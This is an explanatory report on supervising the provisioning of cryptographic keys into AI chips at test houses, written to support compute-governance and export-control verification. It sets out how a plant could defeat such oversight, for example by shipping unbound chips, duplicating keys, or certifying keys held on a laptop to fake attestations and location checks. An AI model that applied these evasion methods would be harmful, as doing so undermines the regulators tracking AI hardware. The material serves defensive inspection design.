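# Supervised key provisioning of AI chips at wafer test and packaging

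## What provisioning is and why it might make AI chips governable

Provisioning is the stage of manufacturing when the maker gives a chip a secret key, a certificate and its security settings. It happens while the chip is on test equipment, often at a firm that neither designed nor fabricated it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives examples of security hardware already in wide use: Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games check for a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module to stop cheating. Such hardware needs a key that somebody installed, or had the chip generate, before it left the factory, so provisioning is already routine.

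In supervised provisioning, an outside inspector witnesses or audits the work so that every AI chip leaving the plant has a unique identity. This is hardest when the plant is in a rival state, where the designer, the foundry and the test firm may all answer to the government that the inspector is there to check.

Governments now track AI chips mostly through paperwork and serial numbers, with poor results. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment as alleging that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers,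 to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A key inside the silicon is much harder to move to another machine than a sticker, provided that the key was installed properly.

### From wafer to shipment

An AI chip begins as a die, one of many identical rectangles made on a silicon wafer. The largest dies measure about 26 by 33 millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds only about sixty.

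A company that sells a chip may not have made any part of it. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA names TSMC and Samsung as the foundries that fabricate its wafers. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products.

Testing starts before the wafer is cut into individual dies. A machine lowers fine needles onto a die's contact pads, switches it on, runs test patterns and records whether it passed. Engineers call this wafer test, probe or sort. The foundry may do it or send the wafers to an outsourced assembly and test firm (OSAT) such as Amkor. Wafer test is important for provisioning because it is the first time anyone can power up the die's circuits and so write a key into it.

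A saw then cuts the wafer, and the good dies go to packaging. In most AI chips, the compute die sits beside stacks of fast memory on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of wiring that links them. The assembly then goes onto a substrate that connects it to a circuit board, as SemiAnalysis describes. Memory makers supply the stacks already tested. The memory can account for over half the cost of the package, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*, which is a strong reason to find a bad compute die before mounting anything next to it.

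After packaging, final test measures the chips' performance and sorts them into grades. For high-performance chips, TestConX (2026), a trade conference on chip testing, lists two more stages that the industry did not use in 2000. System-level test imitates real working conditions, and burn-in uses heat and voltage to provoke early failures. The chips then go onto boards, into servers and out to customers.

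The number of stops is large and growing. NVIDIA's Blackwell processor puts two compute dies and eight memory chips in one package. Tom's Hardware, citing the head of the test-equipment maker Advantest, reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, because each unit goes through dozens of tests on different tools. An engineer points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* that each die may come from a different supplier and that another company may do the packaging. For a supervisor, this means that equipment connects electrically to the chip many times, at several companies' sites.

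Designs differ in the stage of this chain at which provisioning happens. OpenTitan, an open-source design for the security core of a chip, splits it between two stages. Dies get identifiers and unlock tokens at wafer test, travel in a locked state, and receive their full identity at package test. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, written for a similar open design, lets the company that builds the chip choose the stage.

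### Keys, certificates and attestation

A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly derive the private key. If an inspector sends a chip a random number that nobody has used before and receives a valid signature on it, then something at the other end of the connection currently has access to the private key. A recorded earlier answer would fail the check because it would be a signature on a different number.

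The inspector still needs a way to tell whose key it is. A certificate provides this through a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. A certificate authority, normally the chip's designer, signs it. The authority's private key is the most valuable secret in the system, since anyone who had it could certify any key as belonging to a genuine chip. Designers therefore keep it in an HSM (hardware security module), a tamper-resistant computer that signs data on request and does not release the key. The HSM may be on the test floor or at headquarters. In either place it works on the data it receives, and a request from a laptop beside the tester can look exactly like a request from a chip unless the procedure requires further evidence.

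Inside the chip, a small protected part called the root of trust holds the secret and checks the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The secret and the security settings are stored in fuses, on-chip memory that a tester can write only once. Either equipment writes the secret in from outside, which is called injection, or the chip makes it internally, which is called self-generation. The result is meant to last; an OpenTitan chip, for example, keeps the same basic identity for the lifetime of the silicon.

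Attestation uses all of these parts. When the chip starts, the root of trust computes a digest of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. A remote verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns its certificate and a signature over the digest and the random number. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, checks the certificate against the authority's key, and compares the digest with a list of approved firmware.

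In practice, the device identity key often certifies other keys, which then sign such reports. In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the manufacturer's identity for the device endorses the hardware, the early boot code and the owner's identity, and the owner's identity covers the key that the operating system uses for attestation. If the first key in that chain is bad, every later report is unreliable.

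NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips already offer attestation. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for enforcing location limits over mobile networks, this attestation covers the state of the firmware and whether the chip is in confidential-computing mode, but not the chip's location.

A laptop that held a chip's private key could return the same signatures as the chip. So attestation is evidence about a chip only to the extent that the key is in that chip and nowhere else. That depends first on what happened at the test house, and later on how well the chip resists attack.

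### What governance proposals want from a chip's identity

The simplest use of a chip's identity is a registry, a list of certified chips that an authority can check counts and attestations against. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose registering every high-performance chip at manufacture and giving it a cryptographic identifier. A central record would then track its ownership, transfers, location and declared purpose. Avellar and Grunewald describe a more modest version for the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The agency would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners, say, 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. They warn that an owner might send a replica with the right markings. For on-site inspections, they suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming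 their identity through cryptographic attestation with the chip powered on.

Location checks build on the registry, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) presents them as a way to support one. In the method described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip responds with its authenticated identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours such a system backed by physical inspections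 but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

This use of a chip identity is the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry some mechanism for detecting diversion. Location pings are one permitted option, and on-site audits are another. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and negotiators are now considering it for the annual US defence bill. Rehman expects the defence bill's final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Chip Security Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry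 Group's Doubts*, 2026).

A ping, though, measures the distance to whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protection of the private key the main security issue for on-chip location checks, since anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's position. They are considering an attacker who breaks into a finished chip, but a plant that kept a copy of each key at provisioning could fake positions without breaking into any chips.

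Operating licences go further, because they can stop a chip from working. CNAS proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip that would block the chip unless it had valid firmware and, where required, a current licence. A licence for one chip has to identify that chip, and if two chips share an identity, one licence may well run both.

Some proposals would also have chips report how they are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would produce trustworthy statements about how much computation a training run used or how many processors took part. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to verify such claims and, optionally, enforce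 rules.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of AI chips are what the owner says they are, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Both depend on provisioning. If a key exists outside its proper chip, software can sign false reports about declared uses. A chip with no identity can be used without appearing in any report, so undeclared use can go unnoticed even when every report is honest.

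Some ways of governing AI chips, such as physical inspection, whistleblowers and power meters in data centres, need no on-chip key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licence design that doesn't require anyone to write a secret to each chip. Thousands of tiny licence-checking blocks are spread over the chip. The authority's public key is part of the silicon pattern, and each block generates its own random numbers. With that design alone, however, the authority could not tell whose chip it was licensing.

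Another alternative is to identify chips without stored keys. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify processors by their physical variations and report up to 100% correct re-identification in small-scale tests. This would remove the problem of copied keys, but chips could still be missing from the records, because someone has to measure every genuine chip once and record the result. The obvious place to do that is again the test floor.

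Governing AI chips would also require other mechanisms that sound provisioning would not supply. Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering of computation, are the least mature.

### The four conditions

The case for supervising provisioning rests on a claim that is easy to overstate. Provisioning makes a chip governable only if:

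1. the chip does not work without it;
2. every working die passes through it;
3. each identity sits in exactly one die;
4. the chip design honours the rules attached to that identity.

The first condition is that the chip must be designed not to run AI workloads until it is provisioned. A Caliptra device starts with all its fuses at zero, and the designer decides whether a die in that blank state can run AI workloads. If it can, a plant that wants unregistered chips can skip provisioning. Some locking schemes aim to make a blank die useless.

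The better the first condition holds, the less work the second one takes. If the chips had a perfect lock that only a supervised process could open, a die that slipped past the inspector would not work, so nobody would need to count dies. With a weak lock, or none, the inspector has to establish that every working die went through the process, including engineering samples, rejected dies and any dies processed on the night shift.

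The third condition requires a careful definition of one chip. Blackwell has two compute dies in a package. If a design gives only one of them a root of trust, the other leaves wafer test as working silicon without its own identity. The rules then need to include a reason this is acceptable, for instance that the second die cannot compute unless the first enables it. Provisioning can ensure that a key is in one die on the day of shipment. After that, whether the condition still holds depends on the chip's resistance to physical attack, and CNAS notes that makers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

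Provisioning can do least about the fourth condition. Even if every die gets its own key, no copies exist and the registry is perfect, the designer could have built in a mode that ignores expired licences or signs whatever usage figures the owner supplies. A correctly identified chip could therefore still send false reports. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification, and they treat checking a scanned hardware layout against the design files as an open research problem. An American designer selling abroad under American rules has something to lose from a hidden mode, but a designer in a rival state's own supply chain may be acting on orders. In that case, the fourth condition looks like the hardest of the four to meet.

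These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An authority also needs an up-to-date registry and a way to respond when a chip goes missing.

### The three discrepancies

If the second and third conditions hold, working chips and certificates match one to one. An inspector looks for three kinds of mismatch.

An unbound chip is a working chip that leaves the plant without a certified identity. Suppose a test house receives 1,000 working chips, provisions 990, and wrongly logs the other ten as electrical failures. Those ten leave as scrap, and because they are in no registry, nobody will notice that they never check in.

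A duplicated key is one private key present in two or more chips, so their responses appear to come from a single chip. If the equipment injects the same key into two chips, one could go to a declared data centre in Malaysia and answer every location check while the other goes somewhere else and stays off the network. The registry would show only one chip, in good standing.

A certificate without a chip certifies a key held outside any genuine chip. Suppose a technician generates a key pair on a laptop, attaches a made-up die identifier and inserts the public key into the queue for the signing HSM. The HSM returns a cryptographically valid certificate. The technician can then use the laptop to impersonate a chip that does not exist and sign reports of harmless work that no chip did.

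Counting alone does not find these. Let *N* be the number of working chips that leave the plant and *C* the number of certificates, with one certificate per key and at most one certified key per chip. Let *U* be the unbound chips, *D* the surplus copies (a key in three chips counts as two) and *E* the certificates without a chip. Then *C* − *E* certificates have at least one chip behind them, the chips that hold a certified key number *C* − *E* + *D*, and adding the unbound ones gives

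*N* − *C* = *U* + *D* − *E*.

The totals agree whenever *U* + *D* = *E*. If a plant produces 1,000 chips and hides the fact that ten are unbound, it can still show 1,000 certificates by obtaining ten for keys on a laptop. The plant can then use the laptop to answer as ten compliant chips while the real ones run unseen. To catch this, the inspector has to tie each certificate to a particular die.

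The three also differ in how they can be detected after shipment. A certificate without a chip is exposed as soon as someone asks to see and test the chip. A duplicated key is exposed if both copies respond from distant places at nearly the same time, which a careful cheat will avoid. An unbound chip sends no signal that a registry could check, so once it has left the plant, customs officers and intelligence agencies have to find it.

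## Putting an identity into a chip, step by step

OpenTitan's flow is a good one to follow in detail because the project publishes its specifications and the code that runs on the chip during provisioning. lowRISC, which maintains the project, offers the design both as a stand-alone security chip called Earl Grey and as blocks to build into larger chips. An AI chip would need a built-in version, because anyone who can rework a circuit board can separate a stand-alone security chip from the processor it is meant to identify.

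Provisioning uses two machines on the test floor. The tester connects to the chip's pins, runs the electrical tests and carries messages. The provisioning appliance is a local server with an HSM attached. Off site, one cloud service sets up the appliance and another hosts the registry. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* assumes that neither the foundry nor the OSAT can keep a secret. On the test floor, only the chip and the appliance are supposed to handle secret keys.

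### Wafer test: an identifier and a lock

Each new die starts in a state called RAW, in which it can do almost nothing except accept an unlock token. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, this token is a single secret value shared by all devices and built into the chip's logic. Anyone who learns it can unlock every raw die of that design, so an inspector cannot use it to limit how many dies a plant unlocks.

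The tester sends the token through the chip's debug port, and the die moves to a state called TEST_UNLOCKED. The processor now runs, and the debug and test circuits are open. The tester calibrates the analogue circuits, runs its tests and writes the device identifier into fuses.

The identifier is a 256-bit number. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* assigns 16 bits to the designer, 16 to the product and 64 to the individual device, followed by a 32-bit checksum. The remaining 128 bits are free for each product's own use. The designer can put the wafer lot and the die's X and Y coordinates in the 64 device bits, or fill them with a hash. An inspector should insist on the coordinates, because they tie a certificate to one place on one wafer. The checksum does not protect against fraud, because a plant can compute a correct one for an identifier it has made up.

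Next, the tester writes two more tokens into the die's fuses. TEST_UNLOCK unlocks the die for testing again after transport, and TEST_EXIT lets it leave testing permanently. Software on the chip cannot read the tokens, but they reach the die unencrypted, so the firm that runs wafer test could record them all. The designer decides whether each die gets its own pair. If each die does, the appliance at the packaging site needs a list that matches tokens to die identifiers.

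The tester then puts the die into TEST_LOCKED, which is as inert as RAW, and the wafers go to packaging. The die has an identifier but still no key. The hardware blocks storage of root secrets in the test states because anyone at the debug port might read them then.

A die in TEST_UNLOCKED has a running processor but no identity, and the locking step is optional, which leaves a gap in supervision. The die can also go straight from TEST_UNLOCKED to RMA, the state for examining faulty chips, without any token, and its processor still runs there. So an inspector needs to check the dies a plant sends to failure analysis as closely as the ones it sells.

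### Package test: the key, the certificate and the registry entry

After packaging, the tester reads the identifier through the debug port, and the appliance looks up the matching tokens. TEST_UNLOCK reopens the chip for another round of tests, and the tester logs the identifier with the results. TEST_EXIT then moves the chip into one of three working states. PROD is the normal state and shuts off debug and test access. PROD_END is the same except that the chip can never go back for failure analysis. DEV is for software developers and keeps the debug port open.

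These moves are permanent because the states are recorded in fuses. The chip also uses its state as one of the inputs for computing its keys. Moving a PROD chip to RMA requires a token unique to that chip, and afterward the chip computes different keys and no longer matches its certificate.

Personalisation, the step that gives the chip its key, begins only now. The tester loads a signed program onto the chip, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in its ROM, the permanent code built into the silicon. The chip either receives its secrets or generates them, and the appliance signs a certificate. The tester then installs the firmware that the chip will ship with. Finally, the chip checks its public key against the certificate and reports the result. DEV chips can also go through these steps, and a certified chip with an open debug port is a poor basis for any later attestation,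 so a registry should record the state of each chip.

The appliance sends the finished certificate to the registry. OpenTitan's designers expected factory networks to be unreliable, so the appliance can hold messages until the connection returns. The registry may therefore lag behind the day's output, and an inspector comparing the two should wait until the appliance has sent everything before drawing conclusions.

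The tester handles nearly all the traffic and can read the identifiers, tokens, public keys and certificates. The appliance holds the signing keys and whatever secret it uses to recognise genuine chips. What else it holds depends on where the chip's secret comes from.

### Injection and self-generation, message by message

OpenTitan supports both methods. In each, the chip attaches a tag to its message. The tag is a short number computed from the message and a secret that the chip and the appliance share.

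| Step | Injection | Self-generation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | The chip makes a temporary key pair | The chip makes its permanent secrets and writes them to fuses and flash memory |
| Chip to appliance, through the tester | Temporary public key, device identifier, tag | Permanent public key, device identifier, tag |
| Inside the appliance | It checks the tag, creates the chip's secrets and certificate, and encrypts both with a key derived from the temporary public key | It checks the tag and signs a certificate for the permanent public key |
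| Appliance to chip, through the tester | The encrypted package | The certificate, with a tag |
| Inside the chip | The chip checks the sender against a list in its personalisation program, decrypts the package and stores the contents | The chip checks the tag and stores the certificate |

With injection, the appliance has the secret before the chip does. A technician at the tester sees only an encrypted package that only the intended chip can open, so replaying it to a second chip would fail. But whoever controls the appliance's software could keep a copy of the secret, or encrypt the same secret for two chips, and nothing about the finished chips would look wrong.

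The way OpenTitan computes the identity key makes it a little harder to copy. The fuses hold a root secret, and the chip combines it with other values:

creator root key = KDF(fuse secret; flash secret, chip state, device identifier, firmware value, gate secret)

KDF is a one-way key derivation function, and the gate secret is a constant built into the logic. The chip derives its identity key pair from the result. A thief who has only the fuse secret cannot compute the private key. In the injection flow, however, the appliance sends the secrets and the certificate together, so it must compute the chip's public key before the chip does. To do that, it needs all the inputs, including the gate secret. The formula also does not prevent duplicates. Two dies of the same revision have the same gate secret, so they will have the same private key if they receive the same fuse and flash secrets, identifier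 and firmware.

Firms that inject keys already worry about this. A sales sheet from the key-management company Certicom, aimed at makers of devices with HDCP video copy protection, lists the risks that contract manufacturers will program a key twice and that OSATs will lose keys or have them stolen.

Some provisioning systems keep a copy of each device's secret by design. The patent *Onboarding software on secure devices to generate device identities for authentication* describes a server that stores a copy of the secret put into each component at the factory and uses it to generate the finished device's public keys without contacting the device. This is convenient for the manufacturer, but a server that can derive a device's key pair can normally sign as that device. An inspector who finds a database of device secrets may be looking at part of an ordinary commercial product, but the database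 would still defeat the purpose of the supervision.

With self-generation, the secret doesn't need to leave the chip. Someone could still get a copy if the random number generator is predictable, or if the personalisation program leaks the secret through the tester. The designer is responsible for both the generator and the program. Self-generation therefore removes the need to trust the appliance's operator with the chip's secret, but the inspector must still trust the designer, who in a rival state is one of the suspects.

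In OpenTitan's published program for Earl Grey, *ft_personalize.c*, the chip generates its own secrets. The program first logs a hash of itself. The tester's side supplies a hashed token for later failure analysis and some data for the certificates, but no device secrets. The chip writes its secrets, restarts, and creates an unsigned certificate for its identity key and two lower certificates that it signs itself. It exports the set, imports the signed version, and sends out a hash of all its stored certificates. Before finishing, it checks that the security settings in the fuses match those recorded in the certificate.

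An inspector could check one hash against a build of the program that the inspector's own experts have reviewed, and the other against the certificates in the registry. But the program reports its own hash, so a malicious version with a valid signature from the designer could log the reviewed version's hash instead. The inspector therefore needs to capture the program on its way from the tester to the chip and hash it independently.

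### How the signer tells a chip from a laptop

When the appliance receives a public key and a device identifier, it must determine whether they came from a real chip or a laptop. A signature made with the new private key would only prove that the sender has that key. The chip can't present a certificate either, because it is still requesting one.

The usual answer is a secret that real chips already have and laptops do not. In OpenTitan, the chip and the appliance each run an "authentication function" that gives them the same key. The chip then computes

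tag = MAC(shared key, public key, device identifier, message length)

where MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The appliance repeats the calculation and stops if the results differ. A technician who swaps in another public key on the way cannot produce the right tag for it.

*Device Provisioning* leaves out the details of the authentication function, but an inspector would have to know them. The shared key has to be in the chip before personalisation. If it is part of the circuit pattern, every chip has the same key and the foundry could extract it from the design files. If someone writes it at wafer test, each die can have its own, but the wafer-test firm could keep a list of the keys. Separate keys are better for supervision because a leaked key would work for only one identifier, and the appliance could refuse a second request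 for that identifier.

OpenTitan assumes that the foundry does not collude with the OSAT to attack the authentication function. Of the two, only the OSAT is connected to the appliance, but it lacks the shared key, which the foundry may be able to learn. Together, they could generate a key pair on a laptop, compute a correct tag and obtain a genuine certificate that leads up to the designer's root key, just as NVIDIA's device certificates lead up to NVIDIA's.

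The assumption seems reasonable for a designer in California who uses a foundry in one country and a test house in another, because the two firms have little to gain from cheating together and could lose a customer. It seems much less reasonable when both firms answer to the same government. In that case, the inspector has to watch the keys being made and signed instead of relying on the tag.

### Caliptra: the secret comes before production

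Caliptra, the open design for a security core in data-centre chips, uses OpenTitan's lifecycle controller but gives the chip its secret at a different point. In *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, Trippel, Munjal and colleagues describe the lifecycle state as a counter in fuses that can only go up. A chip starts in Raw, where it is a "brick". It then passes through up to eight pairs of unlocked and locked test states, followed by the manufacturing state, Manuf, and finally Prod or ProdEnd.

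The sequence in the CHIPS Alliance guide runs as follows:

1. The tester moves the die from Raw to the first test state, tests it and writes the tokens for later moves.
2. After more testing, the tester moves the chip to Manuf.
3. The tester writes the remaining settings and has the chip's unique device secret put into fuses.
4. The chip produces a certificate request with an HMAC, a common kind of message authentication code that uses a keyed hash.
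5. The tester passes both to the HSM, which checks the HMAC and signs the certificate.
6. The tester moves the chip to Prod or ProdEnd.

An OpenTitan chip receives its secret in the PROD or PROD_END state, when its debug port is already shut. Caliptra writes the secret one state earlier, in Manuf. In that state the security core's own debug port is normally shut, but someone with a special token can reopen it. An inspector would want to know who holds those tokens and to have proof that each chip moved on to the Prod state.

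The chip can generate the device secret itself, although the guide describes injecting it. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification describes a routine in which the tester sets a request bit, and the chip draws a 512-bit value from its internal random number generator and writes it to the fuses. The chip then writes a digest that locks that part of the fuses against changes. It tells the tester only whether the operation succeeded. This routine works in "subsystem" mode, where Caliptra has its own fuse controller. In the simpler "passive" mode, the surrounding chip has to supply the secret, and the inspector needs to find out how the secret got there.

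Before using the fuse value, the chip decrypts it with a key built into the logic of every chip of that class. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* architecture specification lists this as the defence against a malicious manufacturer who plants device secrets of its own choosing. A test house that chose the fuse values would still not know the resulting keys. But the designer knows the class key, and the foundry could probably recover it from the circuit layout. The defence works against a test house acting alone, much like OpenTitan's tag. The specification calls operational security during manufacturing critical but leaves it out of scope.

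The chip derives two identity key pairs from the device secret. One uses elliptic curves, the usual method today, and the other uses ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum signature scheme, designed to withstand attack by a quantum computer. For each pair, the chip makes a certificate request, signs it with the new private key to prove that it holds that key, and adds an authentication code computed with a vendor secret. The signature on each certificate takes up 96 bytes with elliptic curves and 4,627 bytes with ML-DSA-87.

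Having both types is sensible for chips that may have to prove their identity many years from now. It does not add protection against copying, because both keys come from one secret and anyone who has that secret has both. The previous section compared the number of chips with the number of certificates and assumed one certificate per chip, so an inspector has to count each Caliptra pair of certificates as one and check that both belong to the same device.

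Storing the certificate in the chip is optional, so the inspector can't assume it is there. The chip keeps enough information in its fuses to rebuild the certificate's text at start-up, but the signature may be stored elsewhere on the chip or on a server.

Trippel and colleagues also set out who signs a chip's certificate, and when, under three business arrangements. A company that builds chips for itself can sign on the spot or save the requests for later. A vendor selling on the open market signs before shipment. A vendor building for one large customer ships chips that have a device secret but no signed certificate, and the customer signs when they arrive. These chips all leave the plant unbound, so a supervision agreement would have to forbid this arrangement or also put inspectors at the customer's receiving dock.

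Caliptra has another protection against a dishonest factory, called field entropy. The owner, at a secure facility of its own, adds random data to the chip, which mixes it into a second identity. A factory that had kept a copy of the device secret could not compute the second identity's key. This protects owners from manufacturers but does little for an inspector who suspects both. The first identity, which the manufacturer certifies, does not depend on field entropy.

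### Graphcore's design for a hostile production line

Most of these ideas have already appeared together in an AI accelerator. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) describes experimental security hardware that Microsoft Research and the British chip company Graphcore built for Graphcore's GC200 processor and tested on a development board. The paper only outlines the factory process Graphcore would use if the design went into products.

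Its threat model is unusually close to what an inspector faces. The researchers assume that attackers control manufacturing and assembly once the design goes to the foundry, including the equipment that installs firmware and collects certificate requests. They still trust the chip's designers and the certificate issuers.

The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the board. When it first starts, a small permanent program draws a device secret from the hardware random number generator and stores it in a region of flash memory that no other firmware can read. The secret never leaves the microcontroller, and Graphcore never learns it. On each later start, the program derives two values from the secret. One gives the card a stable identity key. The other also depends on the firmware and gives a key that changes when the firmware does.

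The board tester resets the board, and the firmware produces a certificate request for each key. The tester sends the requests to Graphcore, which checks them and issues the certificates.

The difficult case is a factory that replaces the microcontrollers with ones running malicious firmware. Their requests would look normal. Graphcore's proposed defence was a batch secret:

1. Graphcore creates a new secret for each batch of microcontrollers and puts it in the permanent program, which it sends to the factory in encrypted form.
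2. It derives a signing key pair from the secret, keeps only the public half, and issues a certificate for it that expires on the batch's production date.
3. When the tester collects the requests, it also sends the board a fresh random number. The program returns a signed description of itself, called a manifest, that includes the number.
4. Graphcore checks the manifest against the key for that batch before it issues the device certificates.

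A fake microcontroller does not have the batch secret, so it cannot sign the manifest. The random number stops the factory from reusing an old manifest. The expiry date limits how long a stolen batch key would be useful.

The scheme leaves three issues unresolved. The description of the manifest doesn't mention the public keys that the board submits for certification. If the manifest doesn't cover them, a hostile tester could send a real board's manifest with a certificate request generated on a laptop. Discarding the batch private key achieves little if anyone keeps the batch secret, because they could recompute the key from it. The encrypted delivery also relies on a certificate provisioned to the microcontroller before it reaches the factory, so the inspector faces the same problem at the microcontroller's supplier.

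The development board also had only one root of trust for its two AI processors, and the certified identity belonged to the card rather than to each processor. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that someone with physical access could attack the connection between the root of trust and the processors. They propose moving the root of trust onto the processor die in later generations. A registry of AI chips would need that change, because counting cards is not a reliable way to track where each die is.

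### Secrets from the silicon itself

Injection and random generation both leave a secret stored in the chip. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by using a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny, uncontrolled manufacturing differences. A common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight imbalances in its transistors mean that most cells tend to return to their own previous value each time. Another die with the same design gives a different pattern.

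Typically a few per cent of the cells in the pattern come up differently from one start to the next, and a cryptographic key with even one wrong bit is useless. The chip therefore goes through enrolment, usually on the test floor. It takes a reference reading and computes helper data that will let it correct errors later.

As a toy example, suppose the chip reads 10110 from five cells and must keep the secret bit 1. It writes the bit five times, 11111, and combines this with the reading by exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data, which the chip can store openly. At a later start, one cell flips and the reading is 10010. Combining this with the helper data gives 11011. Most of the digits are 1, so the chip recovers 1 as the secret bit. Someone who reads the helper data learns that the original reading was either 10110 or 01001 but not which,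 so the secret stays hidden as long as the cells are not biased towards one value. Real designs use longer and more efficient codes but work in a similar way.

A PUF can supply the chip's key or protect a key that came from outside. Microchip, a maker of microcontrollers, offers the option of protecting an outside key. Its *Key Management* describes how the chip turns a key into a "key code" that only the PUF on that die can convert back, so copying the flash memory to another chip doesn't give a thief the key. By Microchip's formula, the code for a 256-bit key takes 84 bytes. According to the guidance, the manufacturer can discard the original key afterwards, but it could also keep a copy. The PUF prevents copying from the chip, but an inspector can't rely on it to rule out copies made before enrolment.

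When the key comes from the PUF itself, no copy needs to exist outside the chip, so the danger is in enrolment. If the design lets the tester read the raw cells, the plant can combine the reading with the helper data and compute the key. If the plant can repeat enrolment with new helper data, one die may be able to take on a second identity. An inspector should check that the chip permanently disables raw-cell reads and repeat enrolment before it leaves the test floor.

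Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe a certificate flow for OSATs and rate PUFs among the most effective sources of device keys. The flow also allows keys from an internal random number generator, or keys made elsewhere and injected. They describe injection as cost-effective, so a plant may propose it simply because it is cheaper.

Their flow creates the key and its certificate at different times and places. The chip gets its key while it is still on the wafer. The tester reads out the public key, and a signed manifest links it to the die's identifier. The manifest goes to a certificate facility elsewhere, where an authority can sign the certificates with an HSM in an isolated room. The facility returns the certificates to the OSAT, which writes them into the chips during the test after packaging. A certificate contains no secrets, so handling it at a third-party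 site adds no risk of exposure.

This helps supervision because the signing HSM can be in a country that the inspector trusts. However, the facility writes the certificate request using the public key in the manifest. It relies on the manifest's signature as evidence that the public key belongs to a real chip, so whoever controls the key that signs the manifest can get a certificate for another device, such as a laptop. Some dies will also pass wafer test, receive a certificate and then fail in packaging. Unless somebody revokes those certificates, the registry will list chips that do not work, and a plant could use them to cover for working chips that it has hidden.

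One remedy is to issue more certificates during production. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions argues that every hand-off, from wafer to die to package to board, should produce a signed certificate that refers to the previous one. A die that disappeared during packaging would then have an incomplete chain of certificates. The foundry would issue the wafer certificates under the chip designer's authority. This helps a designer who distrusts the foundry, but an inspector who distrusts the designer would want to add its own signature.

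### What each method leaves to check

| Method | Who could have a copy of the secret | What the inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, as in OpenTitan | Whoever controls the appliance or its software | The appliance makes a new secret for each chip, sends it to one chip only and keeps no copy |
| Self-generation, as in OpenTitan and Caliptra | Nobody, if the design is honest; otherwise the designer or anyone the design leaks to | The random number generator, the personalisation program as loaded, and who holds the key behind the tag or HMAC |
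| Self-generation with a batch secret, as in Graphcore's proposal | The same as for self-generation; anyone with the batch secret can also make fakes look genuine | What happened to the batch secret, whether the manifest covers the public keys, and which processors belong to each card |
| Key derived from a PUF | Anyone who read the raw cells during enrolment | The chip has closed raw access and cannot enrol again |
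| Outside key protected by a PUF, as at Microchip | Whoever made the original key | The originals no longer exist, which is very hard to prove |
| Certificates signed off site, as Chowdhury and colleagues describe | Depends on the source of the key | Who controls the manifest key, and whether somebody revokes the certificates of dies that fail later |

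## Choosing the site and the stage to supervise

All these checks take place at machines in specific buildings, so an inspectorate needs a list of the plants that power up AI chips before sale. It also has to decide which plants to staff permanently and which to cover with records and occasional visits.

### Plants that test NVIDIA's and AMD's chips

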